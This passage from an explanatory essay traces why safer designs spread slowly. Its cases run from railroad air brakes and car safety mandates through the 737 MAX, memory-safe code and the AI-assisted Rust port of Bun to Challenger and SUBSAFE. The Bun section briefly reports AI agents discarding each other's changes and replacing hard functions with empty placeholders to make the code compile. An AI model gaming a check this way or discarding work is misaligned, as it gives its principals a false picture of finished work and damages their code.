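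This calculation overstates the problem, because a train can stop without a working brake on every car. A yard crew could put the equipped cars directly behind the locomotive and let the engineer brake with those. When 90 percent of cars are equipped, a 30-car train has 27 equipped cars on average, and sorting makes all of them usable. If the crew leaves the cars in random order, the pipe runs through only about the first nine, on average, before a car without one interrupts it. But sorting took time, and the unbraked cars at the back still pushed against the braked ones in front. Sorting also achieved little in the early years. In 1889, when roughly 8 percent of cars were equipped, a 30-car train had two or three equipped cars on average.

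The assumption of random mixing is also too simple. Some cars stayed on their owner's line or travelled in groups, so a railroad that equipped only part of its fleet could benefit more by choosing which cars to equip. The Pennsylvania Railroad, for instance, bought air brakes for its livestock cars, which carried valuable cargo.

### The Burlington trials

In the mid-1880s the air brake also had a fault that made it dangerous on long freight trains. Managers of the Union Pacific, the Southern Pacific and the Santa Fe wrote to the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad about the violent shocks they had experienced with it.

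The Master Car-Builders' Association, whose members were the railroad officers responsible for cars, took up the problem. It worked to keep parts uniform so that one company could repair another's cars. In 1885 its committee on freight-car brakes concluded that only thorough comparative trials could settle which brake to use. The Burlington railroad provided the track, at Burlington, Iowa, and one of its officers, Godfrey Rhodes, had become the committee's chairman.

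Five brakes competed in 1886. Three worked through the buffers between the cars, and the shocks they caused soon ruled them out. Westinghouse's brake did well in ordinary stops but failed in emergencies. The engineer could let air out of the pipe only at the locomotive, so the pressure fell at the front of the train long before it fell at the back. On a fifty-car train, the last brake took about twenty seconds to come on fully, and in that time the rear cars ran into the slowing cars ahead. The committee rejected all the brakes and invited manufacturers to try again the following spring.

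Westinghouse responded with a new triple valve, which he explained in his patent, *Fluid-Pressure Automatic-Brake Mechanism*, filed in November 1886. In an emergency stop, the valve on each car opened its own outlet, so a fifty-car train let air out of the pipe in fifty places instead of one. The air went into the brake cylinders, where it helped apply the brakes. The time for the fiftieth car's brake to apply fell from about twenty seconds to six.

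Westinghouse could not test the faster-acting valve on a fifty-car train before the second trials, in May 1887, where the shocks were worse than before. Each brake now gripped so much harder that the faster action could not make up for it. The shocks threw observers in the last car along its whole length, and at least one person broke a leg.

Brakes with electrically operated valves did much better, because an electric signal reached every car at almost the same moment. The committee judged this the best type for long freight trains, but it wanted more evidence of reliability and recommended no particular brake. One electric brake had worked perfectly until the last stop, when a broken wire disabled it. Westinghouse doubted that anybody would look after the wiring. "A freight car has no father or mother", he used to say, meaning that it traveled all over the continent and stood for weeks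 on remote sidings. The sharing of cars therefore affected the design too, since the brake had to survive neglect by companies that did not own the car.

Within a few months Westinghouse had solved the problem with air alone. He enlarged the pipe and altered the valve again, so that the drop in pressure travelled down the train almost immediately. Prout, who knew and admired Westinghouse, tells the story as a triumph over nearly universal doubt, but Usselman gives much the same technical account.

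The trials show that interdependence cannot explain all of the delay. Before the autumn of 1887, no air brake could make an emergency stop with a fifty-car train without dangerous shocks, so railroads that ran such trains had a good reason to wait. That reason then disappeared, but two years later more than 90% of freight cars still had no air brakes.

The association's work did produce a common test. The Master Car-Builders' committee had set a limit on shocks, and in May 1893 the *Railroad Gazette*, a trade weekly, used it to judge a rival manufacturer's brake. The *Gazette* reported that the brake's shocks in one trial were nearly double the limit. Any manufacturer could try to meet such a limit with its own mechanism.

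### The Safety Appliance Act

Several states had passed their own railroad safety laws by the mid-1880s. Their requirements conflicted, so some railroads wanted a single federal rule, but most of the industry opposed regulation because of its cost. The ICC, the unions and the Iowa railroad commissioner L. S. Coffin, a popular campaigner, pressed for a law. On 2 March 1893, four years after Britain legislated on passenger-train brakes, the United States enacted *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually known as the Safety Appliance Act.

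The act required automatic couplers on every car in interstate traffic from 1 January 1898. It required brakes on only enough cars in each train for the engineer to control the train's speed without brakemen using hand brakes. A railroad had to pay $100 for each violation.

The act also gave railroads more reason to equip their cars early. A railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars could lawfully refuse cars from a connecting line if their brakes did not work with its own. Before 1893, a company that delayed could keep sending unbraked cars into other companies' trains. After the act, it risked losing that traffic, and the risk grew as more railroads complied.

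Congress mostly relied on the industry for technical details. It gave the American Railway Association ninety days to choose a standard height for drawbars, the bars that join one car to the next, and told the ICC to choose one if the association didn't. The ICC adopted the association's proposal in June 1893.

Compliance was slow. *Safety Appliances on Cars and Engines* (1898), an item in the *Railroad Gazette*, gives the ICC's figures up to 1897. By then 42 companies, most of them very small lines, had couplers and train brakes on all their equipment, 483 had equipped only part of it, and 127 had taken no steps to comply. Many railroads said that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to buy brakes. The act allowed the ICC to extend the deadline for good cause, and the agency extended it to 1 August 1900.

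In 1903 Congress replaced the vague standard of "enough" brakes with a requirement that at least 50 percent of the cars in a train have them. The ICC raised the minimum to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. A percentage minimum is much easier to meet than a requirement that every car have brakes. When 90 percent of all cars have brakes, about 82 percent of randomly assembled 30-car trains meet the 85 percent minimum, but only 4 percent have brakes on every car. By raising the minimum in steps, the ICC could get more use out of the braked cars as their number grew, without waiting for the last few cars to be equipped.

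In McDonald's figures, deaths in coupling and uncoupling cars fell from 310 in 1893 to 198 in 1908, even though the number of trainmen rose by more than half. Most of that improvement presumably came from the automatic couplers, and the figures do not isolate the effect of the brakes.

### Did the railroads have good reason to wait?

In 1966 the economic historian Albert Fishlow argued that the railroads had acted rationally in putting off air brakes, because the brakes saved them little money. He compared the brakes with steel rails, which cost much more than iron ones but lasted far longer and carried heavier trains. By 1890 railroads had laid steel rails on 80 percent of their track, though no law required it. The industry was evidently willing to invest heavily when it expected a return.

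The main economic advantage of air brakes and automatic couplers was that trains could run faster. Fishlow thought this was worth little, since freight cars spent most of their time standing in yards or waiting for loads. Doubling train speeds would have reduced the number of cars needed by less than 10 percent, and faster trains used more fuel. He estimated that without the two devices, American railroads would have spent about $77 million more in 1910, raising their rates by about 3 percent, whereas steel rails saved them about $479 million.

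Fishlow also considered interdependence as an explanation but gave it little weight. He argued that many railroads were so large that exchanging cars was not their main concern, and that Congress did not prescribe one type of brake. But Congress let railroads refuse cars with incompatible brakes, so lawmakers apparently did regard exchange as a problem.

Usselman accepts that Fishlow's calculation may be correct in hindsight, but he objects that railroad managers did not know the answer when they had to decide. He found managers arguing about what higher speeds would be worth in the Burlington's internal letters from 1884 and the published debates of the Master Car-Builders. Fishlow had ruled out ignorance as a cause of the delay because the properties of the brake were well known. The two historians disagree mainly about whether ignorance contributed to the delay. Usselman has more direct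 evidence of opinion in the 1880s, because a saving calculated for 1910 cannot show what managers expected in 1884.

But Usselman's evidence does not refute the claim that the financial gain was small. Managers may delay simply because they are unsure whether a device will pay, like the firm in the earlier example that waits for its rival to test a design. Interdependence strengthens Fishlow's case in one respect. His $77 million is the industry's gain when every railroad has the devices, compared with when none does. A railroad that adopted them alone would have received less than its share of that sum, so a small gain for the industry meant an even smaller one for the first adopter.

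Neither argument shows that the delay was good for society. Fishlow left safety out of his total because accidents cost the railroads only about $50 million in 1910, and he could not tell whether the devices had raised or lowered that figure. But a railroad's accident costs may not include everything an injured brakeman and his family lost. Before the act, the law could treat a worker who knowingly used dangerous equipment as having accepted the risk. The act ended this for injuries from cars and trains that did not meet its requirements.

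### Standards shared by competitors

The railroads needed to agree on what a brake had to do, and each needed some assurance that the others would fit it. The Master Car-Builders' trials and the limit on shocks helped them agree, but only the act set a deadline for everyone. An industry can sometimes provide that assurance itself. In the 1930s the American Railway Association required a new type of Westinghouse brake on new freight cars, but after three years on the market it was on only 30,000 cars, while about two million still had older types. *Time* reported that 80 percent of the association's members then voted to convert the old cars within ten years, and that the vote bound the rest. But a set of brakes cost $145, and most railroads had no cash to spare.

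A shared standard can also come too early. If the Master Car-Builders had made the Westinghouse brake of 1886 compulsory, they would have spread its shocks to every long freight train in the country. If they had committed the industry to electric valves in 1887, railroads would have had to maintain wiring that had already failed in a trial. A limit on shocks carried less of this risk, because manufacturers could change the mechanism and still comply. But the parts that connect one company's car to another's, such as hoses and drawbars, have to fit, so the railroads needed an exact specification for them.

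When everyone uses the same design, its owner can have considerable power. Westinghouse insisted on standard parts from the beginning, and his patents kept most competitors away from the fast-acting valve. According to Prout, one rival built a good business only because Westinghouse had neglected to patent a simpler way of letting out the air. Volvo avoided this problem by letting others use its seat-belt patent for free.

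Designs that depend on other users tend to start among companies or trains that exchange little with others. Electric control of air brakes eventually returned in a more reliable form, and *ECP Brake Revenue Service Testing Update* (Carlson, 1997) lists nine North American trains that used it. Several were unit trains, which carry a single commodity such as coal and usually keep the same cars together. The railroads' association had not yet chosen a standard connector and was still planning tests of whether different manufacturers' systems would work together. Such early use can prove that a design works, but, as with the western railroads' air brakes, it does little to convert the cars that railroads share.

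## Replacing equipment and code already in use

A safer design can spread slowly even when everyone agrees it is better and no company has to wait for another. It must still replace or work with the installed base, meaning the equipment, code, training and certificates already in use. Cars are the simplest case, because they eventually wear out and registration records show roughly how many have a given feature.

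### How long the car fleet takes to change

The Highway Loss Data Institute, an offshoot of IIHS, forecasts when safety features will reach 95 percent of registered vehicles in the United States. It combines data on which models offered each feature with registration records, then projects sales and scrapping. In its 2024 forecast, most features take between 35 and 48 years from their introduction to reach that share.

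| Feature | First model year | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Expected to reach 95% | Years from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 57% | 2040 | 38 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 2045 | 38 |
| Automatic braking in reverse | 2013 | 7% | 2050 | 37 |

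The figures for stability control include vehicles on which it was only an option, while the other figures estimate how many vehicles actually have the feature. According to the National Safety Council, the May 2025 edition projects that 78 percent of vehicles will have rear cameras and 55 percent will have automatic emergency braking by 2029. The 2024 edition projected 76 and 51 percent by 2028.

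A mandate can shorten the time carmakers take to fit a safety feature to all their new models, but it doesn't change the cars already on the road. Stability control became compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011. Three years later, only 47 percent of registered vehicles had it or had offered it as an option, and that share was forecast to reach 95 percent in 2034, 23 years after the mandate. In 2015 IIHS estimated that a government requirement to fit various features to all 2016 models would make each feature reach 95 percent of vehicles at most six years sooner. For systems that warn of a frontal crash or brake to prevent one, the date would move from 2045 to 2039.

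A voluntary agreement to add a safety feature to new vehicles also leaves older ones unchanged. Twenty carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all their new light vehicles, and Automotive Fleet reports that the last five met the target in the year ending August 2023. Yet only 28 percent of registered vehicles had the feature in 2023.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough lower bound on how long a new safety feature takes to spread to all cars in use. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*, a Cars.com article, starts from 240 million registered vehicles and sales of 10 million new cars a year. Even if every new car had the feature from the first day, replacing the whole fleet would take 240 ÷ 10 = 24 years, and reaching 95 percent would take about 23.

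This assumes that each new car replaces an old one without the feature. In practice, some nearly new cars get wrecked, and some owners keep old ones for decades. If owners scrapped cars at random, the share without the feature would shrink by one twenty-fourth each year, and it would take about 70 years for 95 percent of cars to have it. The real fleet is between these extremes but much closer to the first, because owners are more likely to scrap old cars.

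The bound also depends on which vehicles are counted. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives 289 million light vehicles, including light trucks, and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024, so the bound is 18 years. The average age of a vehicle is still rising, so this figure does not mean Americans now replace their vehicles faster. The company estimates that 4.5 percent of vehicles are scrapped each year, and at that rate it takes about 22 years to scrap as many vehicles as are now in use.

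Longer-lasting cars may help explain why the forecast date for stability control has moved later. The year it was expected to reach 95 percent was 2029 in the 2012 edition, 2032 in the 2015 edition, 2035 in the 2022 edition and 2034 in the 2024 edition. Vehicles with stability control also stay in use longer than those without it, according to IIHS. That could slow the spread of later safety features.

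### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots' training and regulators' certificates can hold back a new design as much as old machines can. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new small airliner. But after American Airlines ordered the new Airbus, Boeing decided in August 2011 to put new engines on the 737 instead, and called this version the 737 MAX.

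Keeping the 737's old airframe saved Boeing years of development while its rival was already taking orders. It also let the company apply to amend the plane's existing certificate. Under American rules, the unchanged parts of such an aircraft often have to meet only the older requirements, whereas every part of a new design has to meet the current ones.

Much of the MAX's appeal to airlines was that pilots who already flew the 737 could move to it after a short computer course, without any time in a flight simulator. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, required simulator training.

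The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply upward, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the controls feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. The certification rules did not allow this. A structural fix would have meant changing the aircraft's shape, for example its wing or tail. Boeing instead relied on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle.

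MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful during development. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

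The FAA grounded the MAX for twenty months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the FAA made simulator training compulsory. The aircraft returned to service with the same airframe and engines, so the crashes do not show that Boeing needed an entirely new design. But the wish to avoid retraining had affected the old design, because it gave Boeing a financial reason to make MCAS look like a minor addition, which attracted less scrutiny.

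Keeping aircraft alike can also be safer, because pilots who switch between different cockpits may make mistakes. Boeing made this argument in 2022 about two unfinished versions of the MAX. A 2020 law required a modern cockpit alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022. Congress exempted the two versions on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements, including retrofits to MAX aircraft already in service.

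### Memory-safe programming languages

Software doesn't wear out, so its owner may never have to replace it. Companies still rely on and add to programs they began decades ago, often in C and C++. Programmers using these languages have to manage the computer's memory themselves, and their mistakes in doing so are a major source of security vulnerabilities.

A running program reserves pieces of memory and gives them back when it no longer needs them. A use-after-free error occurs when the program uses a piece of memory after giving it back, when something else may be stored there. In a double free, the program gives back the same piece twice. An out-of-bounds error means reading or writing past the end of a piece. Such errors often just crash the program, but an attacker who can influence the contents of the affected memory may be able to steal data or take control.

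*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives several examples from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In one, the user's own code could release the memory holding a network message after Bun had prepared to send it, and Bun would then send whatever that memory contained.

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors by design. Many of them, such as Java, use a garbage collector, which automatically frees memory that the program no longer needs. This takes extra computing time and can cause pauses, so programmers kept using C and C++ for operating systems and other software that has to be fast. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, has no garbage collector. Each piece of memory has one owner in the program, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that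 could use memory after it has been freed. Out-of-bounds errors are harder to find in advance, so Rust checks for many of them while the program runs and, if it finds one, stops the program before it can damage other memory.

A programmer can bypass some of these rules inside a block marked "unsafe", which is often necessary when Rust code has to work with a C library. The protection is therefore incomplete, but it is part of the design, like Hendershot's string trimmer, while testing is an added safeguard, like a switch on a mower. Bun's developers already ran their tests with a memory-error detector after every change and fed the program unusual inputs around the clock, but they still kept finding use-after-free errors. Microsoft, which had made security a company-wide priority in 2002, reported in 2019 that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were still memory-safety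 errors.

### Android: new code first

Google has found a way to gain much of the benefit without replacing its old code. From about 2019, developers of Android, its operating system for phones, began to write more of their new code in memory-safe languages. These included Java and Kotlin and, from 2021, Rust. They left most of the existing C and C++ code in place. Google's security team has published the results:

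| Year | Memory-safety errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | below 20% |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall merely because other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. Older code becomes safer with age, as long as it is maintained, because programmers gradually find and fix its errors. If half the remaining errors were fixed every two years and no new ones were added, seven-eighths would be gone after six years without anyone replacing the old code. A car without stability control does not improve this way, so the fleet becomes safer only as people replace those cars. Downer's argument for keeping proven aircraft designs also applies to old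 code, since rewriting code that has been corrected over years of use could introduce new errors.

In November 2025 Google reported that Android contained about five million lines of Rust. Its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code and fixed it before release. Google estimated that its C and C++ code had about a thousand times as many such vulnerabilities per line. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the language, because the C and C++ code is older and researchers have had longer to find its faults. Google also improved its testing over the same period, and all these figures are its own. Still, the six-year decline in memory-safety vulnerabilities is hard to explain without the change of language.

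### American guidance and its deadline

The US government has encouraged other companies to make the same change but has not required it. The National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners asked software manufacturers to publish plans for adopting them, and a White House report made the case for them again in February 2024.

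In October 2024, CISA and the FBI set the first firm date when they published a list of bad practices in software security. They called it dangerous to start a new product for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language if there was a suitable alternative. For existing products, they asked manufacturers to publish a memory safety plan by 1 January 2026, but exempted products whose support was due to end before 2030.

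This was much less demanding than the car and railroad mandates. A company could meet the deadline just by publishing a plan, even if most of its old code would remain in use for many years. The guidance was also voluntary, so a manufacturer that missed the date faced no penalty under it. It is unclear how many published a plan. The government had allowed for the problem of code already in use, but a company that expected to lose money on the change had little more reason to make it than before.

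### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

AI could make replacing old code much cheaper. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust while keeping its behaviour the same. AI agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, and could not have added features or fixed security problems during that time. He says Bun would never have done it that way.

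He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express patterns from Zig in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Agents then examined how long each part of the program needed its memory.
2. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes in it.
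3. The first complete version did not compile. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, with 64 of them running at a time.
4. They then fixed failing tests until Bun's entire test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that it supports.

Sumner had to intervene several times. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he changed the instructions. He merged the new version into Bun's main code on 14 May, 11 days after the start. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the computing would have cost about $165,000. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares this with one year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company.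 By that comparison, the computing would have cost about a third as much as the salaries for doing the work by hand.

The result seems to be an improvement. In one test, Bun packaged the same project 2,000 times, and by the end the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. The new version was also 2 to 5 percent faster in most of the benchmarks. The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the developers have since fixed. In one of them, a wrong number in the translated code exposed an old mistake in the handling of long lists of file names. Rust limited the damage by stopping the program, whereas the old version on Mac and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

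Willison (2026), a programmer outside the project, examined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and confirmed that it contained the Rust version of Bun. Claude Code had used that version since 17 June, so it was running on many computers about a month after the merge. But on 19 July Bun itself still offered the Rust version only as a test release. The translation took 11 days, but general adoption took longer.

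The case shows that AI agents can port a large program in daily use within weeks, at least under favourable conditions. It is much weaker evidence of what such a port usually costs or how often one succeeds. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. Companies also have little reason to publicise failed attempts, so one success does not show how often attempts fail. The figure of a year's work by hand is Sumner's own estimate, and the $165,000 excludes his time and the security reviews that followed.

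Bun was also an unusually good candidate. Its tests make more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so the agents could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Gergely thinks a project needs tests of this quality, an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on computing without knowing how well the rewrite will work. Many old programs lack at least the first two, because nobody wrote thorough tests and the programs' authors have left.

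The port also doesn't show how much more secure Bun has become. Sumner reports on crashes, memory leaks and speed, but not on changes in the number of security vulnerabilities. About 4 percent of the new code is inside unsafe blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries. Some of the reduction in memory leaks came from better detection tools, although Sumner says an earlier attempt to fix one of the leaks in Zig failed because the language made it hard to be sure the fix was right.

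If ports like this become routine, Google may have less reason to leave old code alone, since much of the appeal of that policy is that rewriting is expensive. Rewriting could still introduce new errors, and the rest of the installed base would still be in place. A manufacturer that translated an aircraft's flight software in 11 days would still have to convince the regulator that the new version was safe, and retrain pilots if it behaved differently.

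## Who has the authority to change a design

Sumner knew Bun's faults from his own work, directed the project and had the computing to rewrite it, so he could move quickly. In most large organisations these powers belong to different people:

- the power to learn of a hazard, which means receiving the evidence against a design in enough detail to judge it;
- the power to stop work, such as flights, sales or further development, until somebody has dealt with the hazard;
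- the power to pay for a redesign, in engineers' time as well as money.

A hazardous design can stay in use because the engineers who know of the hazard can only write memos, while the managers who could stop work never see the evidence. If the people working on a better design have no say over the old one, the old one stays in use until they finish. All of this happened with the booster rockets of the American space shuttle.

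### The Challenger booster joint

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster.

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. The edge of one case fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, the second as a backup for the first. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rubber. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, based the design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. But the shuttle's O-rings had to withstand most of the pressure at the joint, while tightly fitted insulation shielded the Titan's O-ring from most of it. The Titan's good record was therefore weaker evidence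 for the shuttle's design than it seemed, a problem Downer describes as arising when engineers alter a proven design.

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by pressurizing it with water to about one and a half times the operating pressure. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened. The company's engineers did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the joint. He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

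The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and the evidence from flights soon supported Ray:

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas burns 0.053 inches into an O-ring on the second flight | The review for the next flight does not mention it |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepts that the backup O-ring may not seal once the joint opens | NASA waives its requirement for a backup in March 1983 |
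| February 1984 | Gas damages O-rings in two joints on one flight | NASA accepts up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a test seal held with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas gets past the first O-ring in several joints | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but [...] acceptable" |
| April 1985 | An O-ring near the nozzle loses 0.171 inches and never seals, and gas damages its backup | Marshall forbids further launches in July, then waives the ban for every flight |

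One of the safety checks made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the O-rings to see whether they leaked, and this could blow holes in the putty that later let through jets of hot gas. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between the cases. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights did. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure, because at a lower pressure the putty could hide a bad seal.

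The clearest use of the power to stop launches came in July 1985, when Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, NASA's term for a ban on launching. He waived it for the next six flights and then for *Challenger*. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. Senior NASA officials apparently did not know that the constraint existed.

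Other information also lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of the seals was reduced to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart left out the effect of cold. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, later said that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no dependable backup, he would have insisted on a design change. But senior officials' lack of information explains only part of what happened. On 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall showed NASA headquarters the full history of the seal damage and said that flying was still safe. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Headquarters then had both the evidence and the authority to act on it, but let the flights continue.

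By then Thiokol was working on a new joint. A schedule in the Rogers Commission's hearing records shows that the company informally ordered steel for it in July 1985 and released drawings in October. It sent Marshall a formal change proposal on 20 January 1986, eight days before the accident, and expected the first parts in August.

The engineers doing this work had little support. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management that a failed joint could kill a crew. In his memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he noted that the team working on the seals was unofficial. Thiokol announced a formal task force in August, but on 1 October Bob Ebeling, a manager whose staff worked on it, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether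 he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

The redesign even gave the organisation a reason to stop worrying about the old joint. In December 1985 Thiokol, at Marshall's request, proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, citing the task force's redesign work as one reason. Five days before *Challenger*'s launch, somebody marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but the system no longer flagged the launch constraint when managers reviewed the flight.

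On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Ebeling and his colleagues tried to persuade Marshall's managers by telephone to wait, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*. Cold rubber seals are stiff and follow a moving joint too slowly. The managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged seals, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and *Challenger* launched with its joints at about 31°F.

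The shuttle flew again in September 1988, almost eleven years after Ray recommended a redesign. According to Make Tech Easier, a technology website, the new joint had a third O-ring, a metal feature that kept the joint from opening, and heaters. The metal feature was a structural change, and the heaters were an add-on safeguard. Thiokol had already drawn a new joint before the accident, but the shuttle kept flying with the old one until the accident ended that practice.

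### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and attributed them to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. The designers had expected no erosion. After the first damage, NASA treated some erosion as acceptable, and after worse damage it accepted more.

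*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaughan's view that the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, because their organisation kept giving them reasons to believe it. The commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would do little, because the organisation would lead their successors to the same beliefs.

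The paperwork fits Vaughan's account fairly well, because NASA accepted much of the damage in its ordinary reviews. But some people never saw the damage as normal. Ray objected from the beginning and Boisjoly near the end, so the organisation as a whole still had the knowledge it needed.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Success on one flight is weak evidence that the next will succeed. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI website, reports that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight and engineers at 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. At that rate, NASA had about a 70 percent chance ((1 − 1/67.5)²⁴) of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss, even though the shuttle was far more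 dangerous than the managers believed.

### Submarine certification after USS Thresher

The US Navy organised the three powers differently after the submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. According to the Navy's reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Water shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system that should have brought the boat to the surface. During *Thresher*'s last overhaul, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard. If the rest were similar, the boat had more than 400 substandard joints.

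The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It created a safety programme called SUBSAFE that June and issued the certification rules in December, eight months after the loss. To dive without restrictions, a submarine needs a certificate covering its design, materials, construction and testing. Inspectors have to see written proof of each relevant piece of work, however good the work is, and anyone who later repairs a certified part has to document it again.

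One command owns the programme, but it divides the authority between three independent offices. In 2003, programme managers were responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the safety rules. A separate technical authority set those rules and decided on exceptions, and a safety office audited the work, including that of contractors. A submarine programme manager who wanted an exception therefore had to convince somebody with no responsibility for the schedule, whereas Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint. The Navy also writes the requirements into its construction and repair contracts, so compliance is funded from the start.

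Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost another 13 by 2003, but it lost only one, *Scorpion*, in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Reflections on safety*, written 38 years after *Challenger*, reports that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine had ever been lost. Some of the improvement presumably came from better submarines and would have happened without SUBSAFE.

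The claim that no certified submarine has sunk is accurate, but it leaves out boats, such as *Scorpion*, that stayed in service while they waited for certification. Navy documents in the Congressional Record (1999) show that urgent operations sometimes led the Navy to put off part of the safety work and certify a boat for shallower dives only. *Scorpion* had a shortened overhaul in 1967, and the Navy did not expect to certify it fully until 1974. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count it as a vessel covered by SUBSAFE and blame the shortened overhaul for its loss. Sullivan says it was not certified and that the evidence points to causes the programme would not have prevented. Both descriptions of its status can be true, since the programme applied to *Scorpion* but had not finished certifying it.

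### Microsoft in 2002

At Microsoft, one person could use all three powers at once. In July 2001 a self-spreading program called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a memory error in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Some did not know they were running the web server, because Windows 2000 Server installed it by default. Another program, Nimda, attacked the same software in September. The research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives, so poor security had begun to threaten Microsoft's sales.

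On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Within weeks the company halted new development on Windows. For about two months, some 8,500 people took security training, looked for ways to attack their own code and fixed the flaws they found.

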